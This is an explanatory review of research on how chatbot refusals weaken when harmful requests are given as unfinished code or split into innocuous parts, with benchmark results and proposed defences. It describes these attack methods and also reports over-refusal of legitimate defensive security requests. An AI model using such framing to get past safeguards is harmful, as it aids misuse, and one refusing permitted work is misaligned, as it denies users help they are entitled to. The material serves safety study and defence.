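# How partial-code and split requests weaken chatbot refusals, and the defences proposed

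## Refusals, code completion and split requests

A chatbot refuses when it declines to do what its user asked. Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests that could lead to harm, such as a request for a program that steals passwords. But a chatbot that refuses a plain instruction may still help if the user gives it a half-written version of the same program to finish, or asks for the program piece by piece. Researchers have measured both weaknesses and proposed defences, some inside the model and some around it.

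### From predicting text to answering requests

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that computes which token is likely to come next in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To produce a reply, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Developers build this ability through pre-training, in which they give the model the opening of a book, a web discussion or a piece of code and adjust it to predict the rest better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the result a base model and points out that good prediction takes knowledge, since nobody can reliably continue a worked multiplication without knowing how to multiply.

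A base model continues a text rather than doing what it asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to carry out tasks safely. When OpenAI asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, such as to explain gravity or evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern, as if the words were on some random webpage. On a webpage, such a request could easily be part of a list of exercises.

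Instruction tuning is the further training that closes this gap. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did it in three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, they had people write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, they had people rank several outputs for the same prompt, and trained a reward model on the rankings to predict which output a person would prefer. Third, they used reinforcement learning to make the tuned model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly unlocks abilities the base model already had.

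A tuned model still predicts text. As Marks and colleagues describe, the chatbot's software places the user's message in a dialogue format, and the model generates the assistant's turn. The answer is therefore a continuation of a text in which a helpful assistant is about to reply, and tuning changes which continuations are likely.

Programmers also use models for code completion, which is closer to plain prediction. An editor sends the model the code written so far and shows the model's continuation as a suggestion. A completion-style request is any request that gives the model unfinished text or code to continue, instead of a question or an instruction.

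The code a model is given strongly influences the code it writes next. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's coding model Codex produced more bugs when the preceding code contained subtle bugs than when that code was good, even when instructed to write correct code. The report interprets this as the model matching the quality of the code it was given, although it could do better. It also considers whether the unusual input simply confused the model, but thinks this unlikely because the public code in the training data contains plenty of poor work. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found that a single potential bug in the given code cut one model's pass rate on tests by more than half, which fits either explanation. Neither experiment involved a refusal, and both used models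 that are now old.

### How developers add refusals

Making a model better at following instructions also makes it better at following harmful ones. OpenAI said this when it released its tuned models in 2022, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. Safety training is the stage that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers use examples and rewards, as in instruction tuning, and include refusals among the answers they want.

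In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made a LLaMA model substantially safer by adding only a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, without a significant loss of ability on standard tests. When they added too many, the model began to refuse safe prompts that looked a little like unsafe ones, a problem known as over-refusal. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) still lists over-refusal as an unintended consequence of safety tuning.

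*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully with a prompt or to refuse it outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The paper shows how brittle the boundary between the two can be. OpenAI's model o3, trained this way, fully answered a request in one wording and flatly refused it in another, though both wordings asked for the same information.

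Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores what the model writes. During reinforcement learning each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can get a high reward, as can a refusal that offers a useful alternative. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this method made models safer than refusal training did on prompts of unclear intent, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones.

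### Form and scope

People sometimes describe the weakness with code by saying that a chatbot will help if the request is "written as a variable or code fragment". This description conflates a change of form, where the request looks like code to finish, with a change of scope, where the user asks for only part of the program.

A harmless example shows how the two differ. Suppose a company planning a surprise party has told its office chatbot not to write any program that prints the seating plan, in case the guest of honour sees it. The guests' names and table numbers are in a spreadsheet. A program that prints the plan has to read the spreadsheet, sort the names and join two columns, and office workers ask for help with each of those tasks every day. The table shows what information a safeguard has in each case.

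| | The user wants the whole program | The user wants one part |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in a sentence | The message names the seating plan, so the rule plainly applies. | The message asks how to sort a list of names. Nothing connects it with a party. |
| Given as unfinished code | The code may mention the seating plan in its labels, but no sentence asks for anything. | The message holds the start of a sorting routine, with no party in it and no request in words. |

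When a harmful request is merely put in a different form, such as partial code, the message can still contain evidence that it is harmful. The chatbot or its safeguard fails to act on that evidence, perhaps because safety training dealt mostly with requests written as ordinary sentences. A remedy therefore has to improve how the system assesses that one message, for instance by training the model to judge what a piece of code is for, or by checking the finished answer together with the request.

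Reading a split request more carefully does not reveal its purpose. Someone who understood the sorting request perfectly would still find only a request to sort names. Checking the answer does not help either, because a sorting routine is a safe output and a reward of the kind that Yuan and colleagues use would rightly rate it as safe. The purpose can be found only outside the message, such as in the user's other requests.

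A split request asks for a task in parts, none of which shows the whole aim. Researchers call its harmful use a decomposition attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats this as one of two main ways to misuse an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task. The other is prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction reaches the agent through an email or another tool result. The paper describes two layers of defence. The first is the model's own safety training, and the second is a monitor, a separate system that reads the interaction and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The simplest monitors filter incoming and outgoing messages.

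How well a safeguard handles split requests depends largely on whether it keeps a record of earlier ones. A stateless safeguard keeps no record and judges each request separately. In the party example, it would approve the file reading, then the sorting, then the joining, and each approval would be correct for that request alone. A stateful safeguard judges each new request in light of the earlier ones, so it could detect that the columns to be joined hold guests and table numbers. That would not prove the user's purpose, because a caterer checking meal orders might send the same requests in the same order. A record of one conversation also cannot include what the user asked in another.

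The two changes can also occur together, as in the bottom right of the table, and a defence against one does not address the other. A chatbot that treated code as carefully as sentences would catch the opening of the seating program but let the sorting routine through. A monitor that stored all the fragments would still miss their purpose if it could not read code.

Tests have covered these cases unevenly. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of prompts that ask for malicious code. It classifies them by the kind of input, such as a request in words or existing code, and by whether the aim unfolds over one turn or several. Most collections use single requests in words, and only one, MOCHA, is devoted to harmful aims spread across several turns.

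### Why the purpose of code is hard to read

Even a complete program may not reveal its purpose. An administrator might run a routine that copies every recently changed file to another computer as a company's nightly backup, while an intruder could use identical code to steal the files. The difference is whether the person running it has permission. Researchers call software or knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses "dual-use".

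At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live systems against professional attackers with the organisers' approval, so their requests for defensive help are legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 of these requests, put to three models from 2024. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided the useful details as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them, and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis. They refused no requests about log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacking.

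The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of requests without them. They also refused 21.8% of requests that stated the user's authority by mentioning the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of requests that did not. Removing these statements from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. A model might learn not to rely on such claims because an attacker can make them too.

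Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react more to a request's closeness in meaning to harmful material than to single words. A predictor of refusals that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only the suspicious words and the claims of authority scored 0.572. That low score is weak evidence that suspicious words matter little, because the published refusal rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained one, and a feature that rare cannot predict most refusals even if its effect is strong. Either way, the models were responding to a request's resemblance to an attack instead of to who was asking and why, which is what mattered.

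Newer models also have trouble with intent. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, keeping the task and the level of detail as constant as they could. The tasks cover seven areas of harm, including attacks on computer systems. They tested twenty models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted a task as safely handled only if the model stayed safe in all three versions. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more consistent across versions of the same task. Small changes of wording in the ambiguous version could change a model's answer from safe to unsafe. Models also did worse on explanation and troubleshooting than on requests for step-by-step plans, which is a problem for coding assistants, since much of their work is troubleshooting. These results should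 be read with some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own.

### Refusal rates and false alarms

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. On its own, it is a poor measure of quality, because a chatbot that declined every request would score 100%. For example, the office chatbot could fully protect its seating plan by refusing to sort any list.

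Refusal rates from different tests are also hard to compare. Young and Moody separate requests for an explanation of harmful software from requests for the software itself. In their unpublished test, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. The refusal rate for a collection of requests that mixes the two therefore depends on the proportion of each. None of the thirteen collections in their review reports a standard statistic for how closely independent judges agreed on what counted as a refusal.

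The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or conversations that a safeguard flags or blocks. It limits which monitors are practical, since a company can stop or review only a small part of its ordinary traffic. Pramod and colleagues therefore report how much misuse a monitor catches while its false positive rate stays below 10%. That ceiling suits a benchmark, where harmful cases are plentiful, better than a service where they are rare. If a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and ten of them are harmful, a monitor that caught all ten would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations at a false positive rate of 10%, and about 1,000 at 1%.

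## Why a refusal may not start when a request looks like code

A chatbot that refuses to write a program when asked in a sentence, but completes the same program from a half-written draft, can clearly both refuse the request and write the code. The failure happens between reading the draft and writing the first line of the answer. Researchers have proposed several explanations that could all be true. Most of the evidence for them comes from requests in ordinary prose, so applying it to code often requires a further inference.

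### Safety training covers fewer kinds of text

Safety training uses far fewer examples than pre-training, and most of them are probably requests in plain sentences. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in 2023 that many failures of refusal come from this difference, which they called mismatched generalization. A model may understand an input even though its safety training included nothing similar. In the party example, a model that had learned to refuse requests to print the seating plan might still complete a function that prints it, because its training included no refusals to complete a function.

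If this is right, extra refusal training on ordinary requests should help less with code than with other forms. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check, although the researchers collected its figures to compare defences. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a public set of harmful prompts paired with refusals. Llama's compliance with persuasively reworded harmful requests fell from 65.5% to 3.7%, but its compliance with harmful requests recast as code rose from 35.0% to 45.5%. Qwen's compliance fell from 72.8% to 27.5% on reworded requests and rose from 41.7% to 50.5% on code. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the increases may be noise. But if refusals carried over freely between forms, such large gains on reworded requests would probably have come with some improvement on code.

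The training method matters too. With preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, Llama's compliance with the code requests fell to 15.7%, while Qwen's barely changed, at 39.7%.

Mismatched generalization does not predict whether a model will refuse too much or too little when text is unfamiliar. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and in altered scripts. It measured the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. In one altered script it refused 99% of both, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. In another script, Tülu 3 8B refused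 only 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 95% in plain text.

With unfinished code, as with Tülu, the concern is that the model refuses too little. Strange characters may look suspicious in themselves, while half-written code is an everyday input. These studies did not test that idea.

Zhang and colleagues' test messages included a sentence announcing that the text was encoded, so they also measured the effect of that wording separately from the effect of the altered script. In a repeat of the test, the sentence alone accounted for 67 of the 84 points by which the gap shrank for Llama, but it made almost no difference for Qwen. Tests of unfinished code need the same control when they add an unusual instruction, because a fall in refusals could come from either the code or the instruction.

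The harm gap in altered text stayed about 35 points below that in plain text even after more safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested the copies of Tülu that its developers released from successive stages of training. From the first stage to the last, the gap grew from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in altered text. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and the requests were not code, so the result is only an analogy for a coding assistant. It does suggest that a developer should not expect general safety training to bring a neglected form of text level with the others.

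### Refusals depend heavily on the first few words

Mismatched generalization concerns what is missing from the training data. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines what safety training changes in the model. It compares safety-trained chat models, which it calls aligned models, with their base models.

The per-token Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token are at each position in an answer. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the divergence at position *k* is

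*D*ₖ = Σᵥ *P*aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) × log [ *P*aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) / *P*base(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ]

where *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the answer before position *k* and the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly.

Suppose an answer can begin only with "I" or "Sure". If the base model gives "I" a probability of 10% and the aligned model gives it 90%, the divergence is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If both models give each word 50%, the divergence is 0.

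Qi and colleagues measured how far the aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B diverged from their base models along harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mainly changed how answers begin, and once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

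Refusals open in very similar ways. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that all the model's refusals of another 50 harmful requests began with "I".

The first few words of a refusal have a large effect on the rest of the answer. When Qi and colleagues began the base model's answers with a refusal opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. The base model had learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining seldom goes on to comply. Developers can therefore get safe answers in normal use by making a few opening words more likely, without changing much else.

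Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway, so the model gets no examples of this. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training does not penalise what it would have written next. Gu and colleagues add that reinforcement learning usually penalises moving too far from the starting model, which favours small changes at the beginning of an answer.

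None of these experiments used unfinished programs, so applying their results to code is an inference. After half a function, the likely next token is more code, such as a bracket or a variable name. If an editor inserts the model's output straight into the file, a sentence beginning "I cannot" would break the program. A base model would give that sentence almost no probability, so safety training would have to change the probabilities much more to produce a refusal. In the two-word illustration, raising the refusal opening from 10% to 90% takes a divergence of 1.76, while raising it from 0.1% to 90% takes 5.89, over three times as much. A training method that penalises divergence would discourage the larger change, unless the training included enough harmful code to make it worthwhile.

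The obstacle is smaller in a chat window, where the model can write a sentence before any code. But even there, refusals depend on the format, including the special markers that chat software adds after the user's message. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B refused 96.0% of plainly harmful requests with those markers and 58.9% without them. Refusal rates for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B also fell, but by less. A service that only continues a file might not use such markers, and would then lose part of what triggers a refusal. A direct test would compare a model's refusal rates for the same harmful draft with and without room for a sentence before the code.

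### Training a model to return to a refusal

The weakness of shallow alignment follows from how a model assigns a probability to a whole answer. Let *h* be a harmful answer to the request *x*, and let *h*₁ be its first token. Then

*P*(*h* | *x*) = *P*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *P*(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

If the first factor is tiny, the product is tiny even when the second is close to 1. The model then looks safe as long as its answers begin in the usual way, but if an answer begins differently, little remains to stop it.

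Qi and colleagues tried to lower the later factors with what they call safety recovery examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came at once, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They used 256 of these examples to train the chat version of Llama 2 7B further. They also included ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would keep answering those as before.

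When an answer already contained five tokens of harmful text, this training cut the share that ended up harmful from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens already written, the share fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model lost little usefulness. In comparisons with an older model on ordinary instructions, it won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training. Protection was weaker against an attack that automatically searches for text to add to a request, whose success rate fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. Someone able to train the model on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

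The approach seems well suited to code because a refusal would no longer have to come first. A model could write two lines of the seating function and stop with a comment once the function's purpose was clear. But Qi and colleagues tested one model and did not test code separately. A model that learned to refuse in the middle of prose might not do so in the middle of a function, which would be a case of mismatched generalization.

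Gu and colleagues later tried to make use of shallow alignment without retraining the model. Their method starts every answer with one of the tokens that usually begin the model's refusals. For Llama 2 that token is "I", which can also begin a helpful answer, so the model can still help with a harmless request. They report much less harmful output across four models, with little loss of usefulness. The method suits conversation better than code completion, where an "I" at the start of the output would be an error in the program.

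A model can also begin to refuse and still produce harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 110 harmful requests to a coding model that had been further trained on harmful examples. For 32 of them, the model assigned a probability of at least 90% to a refusal opening. In 22 of those cases, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. A test that checked only for a refusal phrase at the start would have counted all 22 as safe.

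Their defence preserves the original model's probabilities for the first token and trains on complete refusals. Using both parts worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Harmful training had caused these failures, so they do not show that an unmodified model would behave this way when given unfinished code. They do show that a model can begin an answer one way and continue it in another, so a repair aimed only at the opening may not last.

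### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

Researchers cannot tell from a harmful answer alone whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. To find out, they examine the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They say that a model recognises harm when its hidden states for harmful requests differ consistently from those for harmless ones.

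The usual measurement takes two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless, and records the hidden state at the same layer and position for each. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

*v* = mean(hidden states for harmful requests) − mean(hidden states for harmless requests)

Researchers can then measure how closely the hidden state for a new request aligns with *v*. They can also add *v* to the model's hidden states to test whether it affects behaviour.

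Arditi and colleagues used this method in 2024 to find a direction tied to refusal, measuring it at the last token before the answer. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a richer internal structure than one direction can capture. A single direction is therefore useful for measuring refusal but does not fully describe it.

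Arditi and colleagues' measurement also did not show whether the direction represented harm or only refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by measuring hidden states at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last marker before the answer begins. They looked at cases where three chat models had made mistakes. At the end of the request, the hidden states for harmful requests that a model had accepted resembled those for harmful requests it had refused, so they mainly reflected harm. At the last marker, the hidden states for accepted harmful requests resembled those for accepted harmless ones, so they mainly reflected the coming decision.

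They then added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because a harmful request now calls for an affirmative word. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". When they added the harmfulness direction, the models began to answer "Certainly", but when they added the refusal direction, the models generally kept answering "No". The harmfulness direction had changed the models' judgment of the request, while the refusal direction had mostly produced negative words.

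Even when harmful requests are written in plain sentences, models accept some without recognising the harm and others despite recognising it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness measurement and applied it to harmful requests that the models had accepted. It flagged 93.9% of them as harmful for Llama 2 7B, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 8B and 54.6% for Qwen2 7B.

Changing the form of a request can weaken refusal without changing its meaning. For example, "The party is on Friday? Yes." makes the same claim as "The party is on Friday." In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared harmful claims written as direct statements, as questions, and as questions followed by an affirmation. They first found that image generators produced the claims more often from affirmed questions than from direct statements. They then looked for the cause in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, a model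 whose internal states they could inspect. Across 108 sets of matching requests, it refused 29.6% of the statements, 19.4% of the affirmed questions and 8.3% of the questions without an affirmation.

Xu and colleagues then selected the 13 sets in which the model had refused the statement but neither of the other versions. In all 13, its output for the affirmed question endorsed the original claim, so it had evidently combined the question with the "Yes". They ran the affirmed question again, this time replacing the hidden states for the last 21 tokens of the prompt, at one layer, with those from the direct statement. The model now refused in 12 of the 13 cases, although the prompt's wording was the same.

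Replacing so much of the internal state locates the difference but does not show what it consists of. Xu and colleagues therefore divided the difference into a part that matched the change from statement to question and a remainder. The matching part restored refusal in 11 cases and the remainder in none. After they removed the component of the matching part that lay along a refusal direction, it restored refusal in only one case. In 105 further samples, the affirmation recovered on average 63% of the refusal signal that the question had removed.

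The 13 cases are few, and the researchers chose them because they showed the mismatch, so 12 of 13 is not an estimate of how often it occurs. None of the requests involved code, but the study makes it plausible that a half-written function could lower a model's refusal signal in a similar way, even if the model understood exactly what the finished program would do.

### Telling the two failures apart for code

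An experiment on code would need harmful and harmless tasks, each written both as a sentence and as unfinished code. Researchers would record the harmfulness signal at the end of the request, the refusal signal just before the answer, and whether the model refused. If the model fails to detect the harm, the harmfulness signal should be the same for harmful and harmless code. If it detects the harm but this does not trigger a refusal, harmful code should produce a high harmfulness signal and a low refusal signal.

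The test needs harmless code for comparison because any code might shift the readings. Researchers could also raise the harmfulness signal for harmful code and see whether refusals return. The result would help show whether the model needs to learn what harmful code looks like, or already recognises it and needs a stronger link between that recognition and refusal.

Nobody appears to have published the whole experiment, but Chua and colleagues have done part of it. They measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for harmful requests that the models had accepted. Requests recast as code gave low readings on both signals and lay close to harmless prompts. Requests that gave the model a persona had a high harmfulness reading but a low refusal reading. On its face, the contrast suggests that the models did not detect the harm in the code.

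There are two reasons to be cautious about the low refusal readings. Chua and colleagues computed the directions from ordinary harmful prompts and harmless chat, and report no comparison with harmless code, so the measure may work badly on code. They suggest including code when computing the directions. They also measured only requests that had succeeded, which makes low refusal readings more likely.

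The measurements taken while the models were answering do not settle the matter, because the paper describes them in two ways. One passage places the answers to code requests in a separate region, with moderate readings on both signals, which would mean that the models partly recognised the harm as they wrote. Another passage groups these answers with harmless ones.

Their defence offers another clue because it trains the model so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, which should help only if there is a harmfulness signal to begin with. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with persuasively reworded requests from 65.5% to 1.0%, but with code requests only from 35.0% to 29.0%. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, compliance with code requests fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. Larger models may recognise more of the harm in code, although the defence also trains refusals directly, which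 could account for some of the improvement.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern in three models used for code. After harmful training, the models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests, even though a simple classifier could still use the models' hidden states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier scored above 0.97 in the late layers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, the researchers caused this compliance by retraining the models, not by presenting requests as unfinished code.

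A high score of this kind also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The classifier may also be detecting something other than harm. Zhang and colleagues could partly separate their harmful requests from the harmless ones by length alone, with a score of 0.654 on the same scale, and withdrew their own attempt to explain refusals from hidden states. Harmless programs matched to the harmful ones in length, vocabulary and form would guard against this error and provide the comparison missing from Chua and colleagues' measurements.

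## How often models refuse unfinished malicious code

Researchers can measure refusals by giving models malicious programs with pieces missing and counting how often they decline to fill the gap. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RMCBench* with eleven models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4 and several small open models. Of their 473 prompts, 282 asked for malicious code in words and 191 contained malicious code for the model to work on. On average, the models refused 40.36% of the prompts in words and 11.52% of those containing code. All eleven refused less often when given code, and GPT-4's refusal rate fell from 53.9% to 8.9%.

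These models are outdated, so their refusal rates do not describe current products. The benchmark is still worth studying because its design shows how many things besides the form of a request can affect a refusal rate.

### Completing and translating malicious code

Chen and colleagues searched 392 public code repositories related to malware and kept 91 self-contained malicious programs. They used these programs to build two tasks. In the completion task, the model receives a program with a part missing, usually only a few lines, and must supply it. In the translation task, the model receives the whole program and must rewrite it in another programming language. The requests written in plain language were based on GPT-3.5's summaries of what the collected code did, which two of the researchers corrected by hand.

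| What the model received | Prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A request in words that uses openly malicious terms | 80 | 60.8% |
| A request in words that only describes what the code does | 102 | 28.4% |
| A request of the second kind with wording meant to get past safeguards | 100 | 36.2% |
| A malicious program to complete | 100 | 15.4% |
| A malicious program to translate | 91 | 7.3% |

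The first two rows differ by 32 percentage points, more than the 29-point gap between words and code overall. That gap shrinks to 17 points when code is compared with the plain descriptions alone. Which comparison is fairer depends on how obvious the programs' purpose is. Chen and colleagues made sure that each unfinished program still contained enough malicious material to recognise, but they report no measure of how obvious it was.

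The prompts in different rows also do not match one to one. The researchers sorted the written requests by whether they contained any of 83 malicious keywords, so the requests in the first two rows are for different programs. They did not request each program once in words and once as code. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how much a model's refusal rate would change if only the form of the request changed.

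The comparison between completion and translation is fairer, because both tasks draw mainly on the same 91 programs and both combine an instruction with malicious code. Nine of the eleven models refused completion more often than translation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task affects refusals even when the inputs have a similar structure. The pattern across models is better evidence than the results for any single model, which are imprecise because each model answered each prompt only once. GPT-4, for example, refused 13 of 100 completions and 4 of 91 translations.

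They do not explain why translation gets fewer refusals, but the data fit two possible reasons. The first is that translation may provide less uplift, meaning what a person can do with a model's help that they could not do without it, since someone who asks for a translation already has the whole program. The second is that translation may look like clerical work that a model can do line by line without considering what the program is for.

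To explain the larger gap between words and code, Chen and colleagues suggest that code takes more effort to understand, which draws the model's attention away from safety. They add that the usual safety training data consist almost entirely of ordinary language, which is the mismatched generalization described earlier. They also argue that longer inputs weaken refusals, but their evidence is doubtful. For each task, their percentages for the different lengths add up to 100, so they appear to show how the refusals were distributed across lengths, not how often models refused at each length. If most prompts were short, most refusals would come from short prompts even if length made no difference.

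### Refusing to run code and refusing to write it

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark from the same year, seems to contradict this result. Young and Moody, who reviewed thirteen test collections, summarise *RedCode* as finding that requests in plain language were rejected less often than requests framed as code. *RedCode* does report this, but the finding comes from the half of the benchmark in which an agent has to run code.

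Guo and colleagues tested 19 agents on 4,050 cases, which range from deleting important system files to running a program that protects passwords poorly. The agent receives either finished code to run or a description in words, from which it must write the code before running it. It works on an isolated practice system, and a script then checks whether it rejected the request, tried and failed, or carried it out. Although they tested 19 agents, Guo and colleagues compared descriptions with finished code on only one, built on GPT-4. They suggest that a description hides the danger because the agent must interpret it first, and that the agent then writes and runs the code without recognising the risk.

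The other half of the benchmark, which is closer to Chen and colleagues' completion task, has 160 prompts, each an unfinished Python function from one of eight families of malware. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of them and GPT-4o refused 19.4%. Guo and colleagues say that this form rarely triggers a refusal, even in models that normally reject malware requests written in ordinary language. They attribute this to the amount of detail in the prompts and to safety training that covered code less thoroughly. But they did not test requests for the same 160 programs in ordinary language, and instead compared their results with other researchers' benchmarks, so their evidence agrees with Chen and colleagues' result but is weaker.

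The results of the two benchmarks can both be right if refusals depend mainly on how plainly a message shows the danger. A short command that deletes the file holding a computer's user accounts shows it plainly. The agents in the execution tests rejected code most often when it touched the operating system or its files, and less often when it was merely faulty. The descriptions in words in those tests could be much blander. In Chen and colleagues' test, by contrast, many of the requests in words named the attack outright, while the purpose of a long program may be clear only from several parts read together.

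The party example shows how the usual pattern can reverse. Suppose someone asks the office chatbot to run one line of code that prints a file named "seating plan". The code contains the forbidden words, but the person could avoid them by asking in a sentence for each name with the number beside it. The chatbot might well refuse the code and accept the sentence, although it would not object to code or sentences in general.

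This explanation is plausible but untested. A proper test would present each task both in words and as code, and in each format ask the model either to write the program or to run it. Neither benchmark has all four combinations, and a result from one agent could be specific to that agent.

The benchmarks agree that models refused malicious code less often in Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system, than in Python. Chen and colleagues found a refusal rate of 0% for Bash and 15.8% for Python. This may be because training covered Python more thoroughly, although Guo and colleagues also suggest that Python tasks may look riskier. The benchmarks also agree that wording meant to get past safeguards made some models refuse more often, presumably because it looked suspicious.

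### Why refusal rates do not compare across tests

GPT-3.5 refused 4% of Chen and colleagues' completion prompts, and GPT-4 refused 13%. In Guo and colleagues' test of unfinished functions, GPT-3.5 refused 87.5% and GPT-4 refused 13.8%. Which model looks more cautious therefore depends on the test. The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the tests also differed in almost everything else.

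How a model is set up can also change how often it refuses. When Guo and colleagues let GPT-3.5 work as an agent that could revise its code after feedback, its refusal rate on the same 160 functions fell from 87.5% to 30.6%.

Young and Moody found such differences throughout the thirteen collections, which range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Some researchers wrote their prompts by hand, some had a model generate them, and others started from real malicious code. Some collections contain only plain requests, while others include many disguised versions of the same request. MalwareBench, for example, has 320 basic requests and eleven altered versions of each. The models tested on it refused 60.93% of the basic requests on average and 39.92% of the altered ones, so either number could be reported as its refusal rate.

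A model's overall refusal rate also depends on the balance between requests for explanations and requests for working code. The gap of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points between the two refusal rates, mentioned earlier, comes from Young and Moody's unpublished companion study, so other researchers cannot yet check it. But any gap would have this effect. If a model refused 95% of requests for explanations and 55% of requests for code, its overall refusal rate would be 87% on a collection with four explanations for every program. With the proportions reversed, it would be 63%.

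Definitions of a harmful answer also vary. Chen and colleagues counted any completion of a malicious program as harmful, even if the added lines would be innocent elsewhere. This is reasonable for a completion task because the finished program is malicious. A judge who saw only the new lines would often call them harmless, and the same model would appear much safer.

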